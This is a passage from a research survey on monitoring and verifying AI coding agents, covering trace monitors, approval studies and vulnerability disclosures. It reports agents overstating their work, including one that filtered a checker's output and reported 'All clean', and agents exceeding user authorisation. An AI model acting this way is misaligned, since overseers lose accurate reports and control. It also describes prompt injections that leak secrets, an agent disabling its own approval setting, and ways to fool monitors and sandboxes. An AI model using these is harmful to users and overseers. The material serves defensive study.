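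The verifiers were capable of recognising the errors. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had actually written and varied both the question and the evidence:

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifiers to judge correctness did not help until they had the facts.

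Zhu and Chang's definition explains why a better verifier would not solve this. Suppose a search returns the same 20 documents from 1920, and prints the same text, for an archive that holds exactly 20 and for one that holds 4,772. The claim that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920 is true of the first archive and false of the second. A rule that compares the claim with the output receives identical inputs in both cases, so it will be wrong about one archive whether it accepts or rejects the claim. It can decline to decide, but it cannot recover the total. Signing the output proves only that the tool printed "Found 20".

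Somebody therefore has to compare the output with what the tool's code did. Jeffries wrote a prompt that asks a coding agent to do this for every formatter in a codebase. Codex and Claude Code each found both defects remaining in the archive's system, and together they reported twelve more. Jeffries knew about the original defects when writing the prompt, so rediscovering them proves little. But running the prompt also revealed problems in two popular open-source agents. In OpenClaw, a tool reported messages outside its window of recent history as not found, and the project has accepted a fix. In Hermes, a file search cut off matching lines after 500 characters without marking the cut.

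## Checks of recorded runs against formal rules

In offline trace validation, developers check the whole trace of a run after it has finished. Software turns the recorded run into a list of typed events, such as "approval" or "payment", and an independent program called a monitor checks the list against formal rules. Researchers can test new rules on thousands of old runs without running the agent again.

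### Rules with objects and time limits

*Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) defines a monitor as something that takes a policy and a stream of time-stamped events and decides whether the policy holds at every point in the stream. The monitor MonPoly predates language-model agents by several years. Its rules use temporal operators like those behind Agent-C, such as "previously", but each operator can have a time limit. Rules can also contain variables, so a rule can require that two events concern the same user or file.

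Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, give the example of a bank that wants to know when anyone withdraws more than $10,000 in total within 30 days. The log is:

```
day 10   Alice withdraws $6,000
day 20   Bob and Dan withdraw $300 each
day 20   Charlie withdraws $2,000
day 30   Alice withdraws $6,000
day 60   Charlie withdraws $9,000
```

MonPoly reports a violation by Alice on day 30, with a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws a total of $11,000 but doesn't break the rule, because the two withdrawals are 40 days apart. No single withdrawal exceeds the limit, so checking each event separately would miss Alice's violation.

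MonPoly accepts rules about the future only if they have a deadline, such as "a manager must approve every published report within six days". It can read events as they happen or from a stored log. Basin and colleagues used it in a project with Google to check logs of more than 26 billion events. Schneider and Traytel produced a computer-checked proof that a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm is correct.

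### An approval before a deletion

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from three benchmarks through MonPoly without modifying it. The benchmarks were AgentDojo; STAC, in which calls that look harmless one by one add up to an attack; and R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Their worked example is chain 395 from STAC:

1. The agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then calls "delete".
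2. The software drops the first two calls, which only read data. It labels the third call an approval and the fourth a destructive action, and tags both with the chain's number.
3. The monitor receives two events, numbered by their position in the log:

```
309   approval(395)
310   destructive(395)
```

4. The rule flags any destructive action without an earlier approval in the same chain. Here the approval comes first, so the monitor flags nothing.

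In chain 0, the agent sends data out with no approval anywhere in the log, and the monitor flags it.

Every chain in STAC is an attack, so the monitor's failure to flag chain 395 counts as a miss. The events show that the agent called a confirmation tool, but not what the approval covered or whether a person gave it. Under the general rule, approval to delete one file would count as permission to delete another.

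### Five general rules on three sets of records

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of this form. Each requires approval before one class of risky action: destroying or cancelling something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device. The AgentDojo figures below come from runs of GPT-4o without a defence.

| Records | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
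|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% (347 of 483) | none in the benchmark |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| AgentDojo, office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| R-Judge | 23.6% (71 of 301) | 16.3% (44 of 270) |

The banking rules caught nearly every attack, but they also flagged most ordinary tasks, since customers ask a banking agent to move money. The detection rate on R-Judge was low because many of its unsafe records contain bad advice or leaked private information, which a rule about the order of calls cannot detect. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could select runs for human review but should not block calls.

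In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule flagged something before the final harmful call. This figure may overstate how much warning the rules give, because they also flag legitimate actions, and an early flag may have been for one of those.

On STAC, MonPoly, its formally verified version, the separately developed monitor DejaVu, and the researchers' own checker all flagged the same 347 chains. That agreement is good evidence that the monitors applied the rules correctly. Since all four programs read the same list of events, it is little evidence that the list was accurate.

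The software classified events by looking for keywords in tool names, which caused mistakes. An early version treated any name containing "ack", meant to match "acknowledge", as an approval. Because "slack" also contains those letters, inviting a user to Slack counted as an approval and suppressed every later flag in that run. Correcting this raised the share of attacks flagged in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

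The final keywords put 47 of 54 tool names in the same class as the human labels did. Using the human labels raised detection on AgentDojo to 79.9%, but also raised the share of harmless runs flagged to 43.9%. The rules became less selective with better labels, which suggests that labeling errors were not the main problem.

### Why rules about history became rules about actions

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to what the benchmarks record. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs they examined in AgentDojo contains an explicit approval, which changes what the rule means:

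```
flag if:  risky action AND no earlier approval
with no approvals in the record:
flag if:  risky action
```

A list of forbidden keywords would give the same result. Time limits could not help either, because none of the three benchmarks records real timestamps.

Better extraction could not recover the missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve a proposed action. STAC's conversations include several user messages, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

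For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policies require agents to ask before making changes. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before a change. Approvals are thus common when the benchmark lets users give them. However, τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so these runs can't be used to measure how well the rules would detect attacks.

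A system that records approvals would let approved payments pass, so the 29.3% rate is a poor estimate of its false alarms. But it would also miss attacks that obtained an approval, as in chain 395.

### Rules about payees and recipients

Some AgentDojo records contain enough history for a more precise rule. In both runs of one banking pair, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money, in that order. The payee appears in the transaction history in the legitimate run, but in the attacked run the payee's account number appears only in the text of an email. A rule therefore has to compare the payee with the earlier data to distinguish the two runs.

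Kekatos and colleagues wrote one rule that flags payments only to payees missing from earlier account data, and another that flags emails only to recipients missing from earlier directory data:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office work, any data sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
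| Office work, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The harmless samples are small, but runs from other models show the same pattern. Across 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed 75 flags. It could not have added any, because it flags a subset of what the general rule flags. The rule reduces false alarms at the risk of missing attacks, and it seems to handle this tradeoff well in banking.

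Replacing the two general rules with the narrower ones helped less when the other general rules stayed in place, because those often flagged the same harmless runs. Across all four kinds of task, the replacement reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 29.0% to 24.2%.

The narrower rules also depend on data that an attacker may be able to influence. The first version treated a payee as known if the name appeared anywhere in the trace in the format of an account record. Kekatos and colleagues found that planted text in that format could defeat the check in 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the office runs that it would otherwise have flagged. They did not rerun the agent, so this result applies only to the monitor.

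They then tied each known payee or recipient to the lookup that had produced it, so that the monitor accepts a value only if it was returned by a lookup the agent actually made. None of the planted text passed this check, and the rates in the table did not change. The two versions gave identical results on ordinary runs, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness.

This repair works only if the lookup returns trustworthy data. It fails if an attacker controls the tool, and presumably also if a genuine lookup returns text written by an outsider, a problem Louck calls echo.

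### Twelve fields for every event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields. Grouped by purpose, they are:

| Fields | What they let a rule check |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | How recently something happened |
| Actor, tool, action | Who did what, and with which tool |
| Object, recipient | Whether two events concern the same file, payee or contact |
| Source, trust domain | Where a value came from and whether to trust that source |
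| Approval identifier | Which approval an action relies on |
| Session identifier | Whether a contact was known before this session |
| State before, state after | What the action changed |

The three benchmarks record tools and actions, and some objects and recipients, but no timestamps, approval identifiers, session identifiers, states or trust domains. The harness has all this information when it makes a call, so recording it should take little extra work. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in their survey, where none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the full chain of records from an agent's sources to its final output.

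Kekatos and colleagues want an approval to cover an exact payee and amount, but the proposed list has no separate field for the amount. It also has no field that would show whether someone had altered the record. An approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

To show what timestamps would make possible, they wrote logs by hand and ran MonPoly on them. One rule allows an agent to export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours:

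```
hour  0   consent
hour 12   export    allowed
hour 48   export    flagged: the consent is 48 hours old
hour 50   consent
hour 60   export    allowed
```

Another rule flags a third use of the same device within six hours. These tests show that the language can express such limits, but they don't measure how often agents break them.

### What an agent does after a block

Replay can show that a rule would have flagged a call, but the rest of the run was recorded after the call went through, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done if blocked. The agent might ask the user for approval and finish the task, repeat the same call until it runs out of steps, or try another route. The 29.3% figure therefore measures how often the rules would interrupt harmless work, and the share of tasks that would fail could be much lower.

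Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a harness that checks tool calls against policies written in Lean 4. They tested it live with five Qwen models on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the checks, 68.9% when the harness blocked calls without giving a reason, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be due to chance.

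Agents rarely recovered a blocked action by meeting the missing requirement and trying again. They did so for 34 of 620 actions blocked without a stated reason and 48 of 526 blocked with one. Even a perfect agent could not have recovered all the rest, because some were forbidden whatever the agent did. One small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions, and recordings of unguarded runs would not show that repetition.

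LeanGuard's fuller log let Sankar and colleagues reproduce all 7,720 decisions from the live runs and search for ways to correct blocked calls, such as refunding the original payment method instead of another one. For 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of an argument's value, the software found a similar call and proved that the policy allowed it. In 22 of those cases the agent later made the corrected call itself, and 16 of the 22 tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but the agents that found the correction may already have been doing better. No agent received a correction from the software, so the log cannot show whether the corrections would have helped.

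### Finding where a run went wrong

Checks against formal rules find only violations that somebody has defined in advance. A language model can check looser instructions, but its judgments are less certain. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used one model to extract rules from agents' prompts and to judge recorded runs against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. Many of the violations were minor, most often writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. More seriously, o4-mini changed accounts without the required identity check in seven instances.

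An agent can also follow every rule and still fail its task. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, built a system that looks for the steps where a coding agent went wrong:

1. It converts logs from different agents into a common format, with separate fields for the action, what the agent saw, the change to the code and the result of any test.
2. It arranges the steps in a tree. Steps that only read or search stay under the current state of the code, while a step that changes something starts a new branch.
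3. A language model searches the tree and names the stage and steps responsible for the failure, with supporting evidence.

The researchers labelled the faulty steps in thousands of runs by hand. When GPT-5 read the raw logs, 16.7% of the steps it named were faulty, and it found 21.5% of all faulty steps. With CodeTracer, these figures rose to 45.0% and 51.5%, while token use fell by almost half. Most of the improvement came from CodeTracer's tree. The labels involve judgement, though two annotators agreed fairly well on a sample.

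Early mistakes are especially hard to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), a similar system, located the decisive error in 19% to 26% of runs when the error came in the first fifth of the steps, compared with 54% to 57% when it came near the middle. When the system named the wrong step, that step usually came after the actual error, often because the error had no visible effect until then.

Running the agent again tests a diagnosis more directly. Li and colleagues gave agents CodeTracer's diagnosis of their failed attempts, with the same budget as before, and success rates improved for every model. A second attempt can succeed by luck, so the fair comparison is with a retry without a diagnosis. According to *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), two other systems, DoVer and AgentDebug, intervene at the suspected step and run the agent from there. Success after the intervention is better evidence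 that the step caused the failure than a label assigned from the log alone.

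## Studies of real coding sessions and of the people who approve them

Recordings of real coding sessions can show what an agent told a user who needed the work and how that user responded. Benchmark runs rarely involve such a user. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, whose developers had installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Its users interrupted the agent or pushed back on about half of all prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

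In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined an earlier version of this collection with another public one and used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work. Objections became rarer over time, but both problems made up a growing share of them. The growth in misreporting's share was no longer statistically clear in separate analyses of code-editor and command-line sessions.

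### Claims that users challenged

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined the misreporting more closely. They started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations and proceeded as follows:

1. They found the disputed statement in the original transcript and recovered the agent's whole report.
2. They kept the case if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error.
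3. They compared the claim with the records of the work and classified the discrepancy.

The comparison in the third step is important because a model may concede an error it did not make when a user insists. For 56 claims the records could not settle the matter. The other 339 fell into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent said a change was complete, but part of the page still used the old controls |
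| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent said a program printed no closing message in test mode, but the user had output that contained it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

In one case of overstated success, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and said the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user complained, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

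The agent had changed the code, but it had not established that the tables would exist. Many of the other cases are similar. In one, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update took its changes from a contributor's separate copy. Signed receipts would have confirmed the tests and the push, but to catch the error, somebody would have had to compare the pull request's latest version with the one the agent had pushed.

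Agents can also discard the evidence themselves. One agent filtered a code checker's output, keeping only a line listing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages.

Handling a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times leave out the gaps before the user's next message, so they do not measure human effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in a random sample from other sessions. An honest report would probably have avoided only part of this time and dissatisfaction, since someone would still have had to finish the work, and failing software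 also annoys people.

### How often reports contain such claims

Cases that begin with a challenge and end with an admission cannot show how common the problem is. They may also distort the four shares, since users are more likely to notice a failed fix than a wrong explanation. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

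The 37% figure includes both false reports and reports with claims that went beyond what the records established, even if those claims happened to be true. One author assigned the labels and another verified them, so they are not two independent judgments. Yang and colleagues excluded claims that the records could not settle, so the figure may be too low.

Baumann and colleagues report that the research organisation Transluce also analysed the SWE-chat collection and found a far smaller figure, with agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions, because a search for sessions with notable overselling would miss many small claims that a line-by-line check would mark as unsupported.

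Neither figure necessarily applies to coding agents in general. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to publish their work, and sessions they abandoned may have left no logs. Yang and colleagues describe their percentage as a result for the sampled reports, not an estimate for the whole collection. Such transcripts are good evidence that an error occurs in real work and of how it happens. They contain little about company codebases, and they cannot show the consequences when a user believed a false claim and never found out.

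### An automatic check

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the four categories to guide a language model's comparison of a report with the trace that preceded it. The baseline was GPT-6 Astra with the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct | Macro-F1 |
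|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 59.71% | 78.75% | 80.42% |

F1 combines the two rates in the middle columns into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. Based on the published rates, about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but its code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which the baseline missed.

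The score may be somewhat inflated because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, their labels could share errors with the detector. They recommend FaithDetector as an aid to reviewers, who should still check the evidence before approving a deployment.

### Reports that carry their evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that when an agent claims something is complete or works, it should identify the file or version concerned, the conditions under which it checked, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, and the test succeeded in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. Under the proposal, the agent would have reported that the isolated test succeeded and that it had not yet checked startup in the real program.

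This requires more than a receipt, which links a claim to a tool call without showing how widely the result applies. A schema could require all four fields in every report, but it could not ensure that the model fills in the last one honestly or thinks of every condition it has not tested.

The proposal could also make agents too cautious if developers reward them only for avoiding false claims. Yang and colleagues suggest testing evaluators with three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one hedged too heavily. Evaluators should give all three the same credit for the task but different scores for the report. Nobody has yet tested whether the new form of report helps developers make better decisions.

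### Careful review of code and of actions

Many harnesses also prompt the user to approve individual actions as the agent works. Some guarantees, such as Progent's limit on an agent's permissions, depend on the user's responses.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among the others, 65 of 97 (67%) said so. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial difference, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42.

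The 61% sounds worse than it is because it includes anyone who often approved even one kind of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Wu and colleagues point out that skipping close review can be reasonable when the action is familiar and the risk is low.

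Respondents who knew about the risks did not review agents' actions more carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did, so few could have caught a bad approval later by checking the logs.

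Respondents who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without careful review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and that agents could preview the effects of other actions in the same way. The survey cannot show whether such previews would help, because careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review other actions closely.

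Self-reports can show whether people think they read a request before approving it, which logs cannot. But people may misremember their habits or describe them too favourably, and those who answer a survey about agents may be unusually interested in the subject. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because respondents had finished implausibly fast. The survey is reasonable evidence that careful code review and careless approval often coexist, but it cannot show how often a user would miss a dangerous request.

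### How often users say yes

Companies that make coding agents can measure directly how often users approve the agents' requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read some kinds of request more critically than others.

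Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when this happened early in a session and about 5% of the time when it happened after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated alternative to human approval.

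Independent research supports the same conclusion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. Policies that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than requiring approval for each action or letting a model decide.

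Approval requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

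People who tire of permission requests often switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Many users have also written rules that let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents by interrupting them rather than by approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can work well for edits that are easy to undo, but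 it may come too late to prevent a deletion or an upload.

### Asking less often

Anthropic and OpenAI responded by reducing the number of approval requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox cut them by 84% in internal use. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

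*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change at OpenAI. In the paper's illustration of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval because they reached outside the sandbox. A second agent reviewed those instead and refused seven. After these refusals, the main agent found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Overall, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

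Trębacz and colleagues warn that automated approval does not guarantee security, and their testers found ways to mislead the reviewing agent. An early version of Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic conceded that the check was arguably worse than having a person carefully review every action.

A harness can guarantee that it prompts a person before a certain kind of call and records the answer, but not that the person reads the request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its experiment suggests that they will do this better if they have not already answered fifty other requests that day.

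## Vulnerability reports and incidents involving agents that can write to code

Programs run many of the files in a code repository, often without anyone's approval, so an agent with write access can do much more than change source code. When a user approves an edit to a project file, however, it usually looks like a change to text that somebody will read later.

### What write access includes

Build scripts and automated workflows run when a developer compiles the project or pushes a change, often on a server that holds secrets the agent doesn't have. Red Hat (2026) describes shared build steps that other projects refer to by branch. Each build runs whatever is on that branch at the time, often with access to deployment keys, cloud secrets or a token that allows writing to the repository. An agent that edits such a step can affect machines and accounts it can't reach directly.

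Adding a dependency, an outside package that a project uses, takes a single line of text, but many package managers then run the package's installation code with the permissions of whoever installs it. The harness can check the added line, but that check doesn't cover the installation code.

A repository's history contains every earlier version of its files, including passwords that somebody committed by mistake and later deleted, so an attacker who copies the history can do more damage than one who copies only the current files. An agent that can rewrite history can also destroy work, or change which code an existing version name refers to, so that other projects using that name run different code.

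Heaton (2026) points out in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that a coding agent on a laptop runs under its user's account, and that the folders it reads often contain the keys for deploying to production. An agent that can read a key and run commands has every permission the key grants.

The agent's settings are usually also stored in files. These can contain permission rules, the addresses of further tools, and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points in a session). If the agent can edit these files, it can give itself permissions that the harness would have refused, and any guarantee based on the old rules no longer holds.

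*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with the files it wrote. Vendors usually restrict what the agent can run and write, but most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues found involved programs outside the sandbox.

### Outside text and agents that hold secrets

In October 2026, the security company Adversa AI showed that a single web page could make GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, leak a developer's secrets. The page contained a prompt injection disguised to get past safety filters. According to Heaton, a file of production passwords and keys reached Adversa's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed this. The agent was in autopilot mode, in which it works without stopping to ask.

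One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Users who leave model selection on automatic can't see which model they have, so they can't know how likely it is to refuse.

GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability, arguing that the user had chosen to have the agent read untrusted content. This argument is partly reasonable, since the user had also turned off the confirmations that might have stopped the leak. But programmers read unfamiliar web pages and packages all the time, so an agent that is safe only with trusted text would have limited use for them.

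A month earlier, Copilot CLI had begun to respect administrators' lists of excluded files on business plans, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). GitHub promises that Copilot won't use those files as context, which is narrower than promising that no command the agent runs can open them.

A similar weakness affected GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents in response to events in a repository. Levi reports in *GitLost* that an outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public ones. The workflow read text from anyone and also had access to private code. Removing either the public input or the private access would have prevented the leak, whatever the model did. CaMeL's policies address the same combination by restricting where data can go once untrusted text has influenced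 a call.

On December 5, 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding 531 web domains that served the same file, according to Abbi Labs' *Breakdown*. The file is presented as a routine for backing up projects and contains instructions for coding agents to copy a project's whole committed history to an outside server. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent has complied.

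### An agent that could change its own permissions

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that GitHub Copilot could edit its own settings in the code editor VS Code without asking the user. One setting controlled whether the agent needed approval for later actions. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to turn off approval and run any command on the developer's machine. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-53773 and released a fix that August.

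Checking the form of the call would not have helped, because changing a settings file is a well-formed edit. The approval rule was reasonable, and the harness enforced it. But the agent could rewrite the file that held the rule, so the rule's strength depended entirely on how well that file was protected.

### Pinned plugins that nobody verified

Coding agents can install plugins, which add tools, instructions and hooks. To protect users from later changes to a plugin, a marketplace can review it once and pin it to a commit hash, a string that identifies one snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

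In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested a plugin's pinned snapshot but never checked what they had received. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. The substituted code ran with all the user's permissions. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the user did not have to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default.

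According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the repair takes one line of code that compares the installed files with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. By September 21, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to repair Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR argues that marketplaces can't solve the problem themselves, because the agent determines which code the pin refers to. A marketplace can block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain code hosts, but this doesn't stop the form that affects Gemini CLI. AIR sells its own marketplace and advertises that its customers were not affected, so it has an interest in making other marketplaces look unsafe. But the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real.

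An attacker still needed control of a plugin's repository. AIR had earlier reported that the repositories behind 925 skills (packaged instructions and scripts for agents) had been open to takeover, affecting 134,000 agents. Some plugins are also not pinned at all. Red Hat warns that a user who reinstalls such a plugin receives whatever is currently on its main branch, so one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs the plugin until someone removes the commit.

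Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary with the definition. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical issue, a category that included exposed secrets as well as malware. A later analysis of almost 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%, and a single group was responsible for more than half of those. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how often people publish skills to do harm. An agent that installs skills without review exposes its user both to malicious skills and to skills with other critical issues.

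### Files written inside a sandbox and trusted outside it

Cohen and colleagues, who work for the company Pillar Security, published seven ways around the sandboxes and approval rules of four coding products in July 2026. Besides Codex and Gemini CLI, they tested two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. They group the failures into four kinds:

| What failed | Products | Vendor's response |
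|---|---|---|
| Programs outside the sandbox ran or obeyed project files that the agent had written | Cursor (three findings), Antigravity (one) | Cursor fixed all three; Google rated its case as hard to exploit |
| An approval rule judged a command by its name alone | Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 |
| The agent could give orders to a privileged background service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called the report informational; the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |
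| The sandbox allowed everything that its designers had not thought to forbid | Antigravity on macOS | Google rated it as hard to exploit |

The four findings about project files matter most for structured tools, because in each the agent wrote only where it was allowed to. The files included editor tasks, a Python environment, data used by the version-control program Git, and agent settings. Developers have long used such files to automate their work, and the programs that read them are designed for files that a person has written or checked.

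Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, describes one of these cases, CVE-2026-48124, in which Cursor accepted a settings file in the format of a different product, Claude Code, as configuration for its own hooks and ran the command in it outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0. Miner notes that the number of such files grows as products adopt one another's formats, and that nobody keeps a complete list of them.

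The Codex failure involved a command on the list of those that could skip approval. The command normally only displays information, but it can write to a file when given certain arguments. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) records a related flaw in Copilot CLI, where the safety check could classify a shell command as read-only even though it contained another, hidden command.

Google downgraded its two cases because an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. Several flaws that Cursor and OpenAI fixed seem to have needed something similar. According to Miner, Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either Antigravity finding. Pillar sells a product that monitors what happens to files after an agent writes them, so it benefits from the conclusion that sandboxes aren't enough. But the fixes and the public advisories support the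 individual findings.

### Incidents in 2025

All the disclosures so far describe what researchers could do in tests or what someone tried to make agents do. Incidents are evidence of actual harm, or at least of a failure outside a test.

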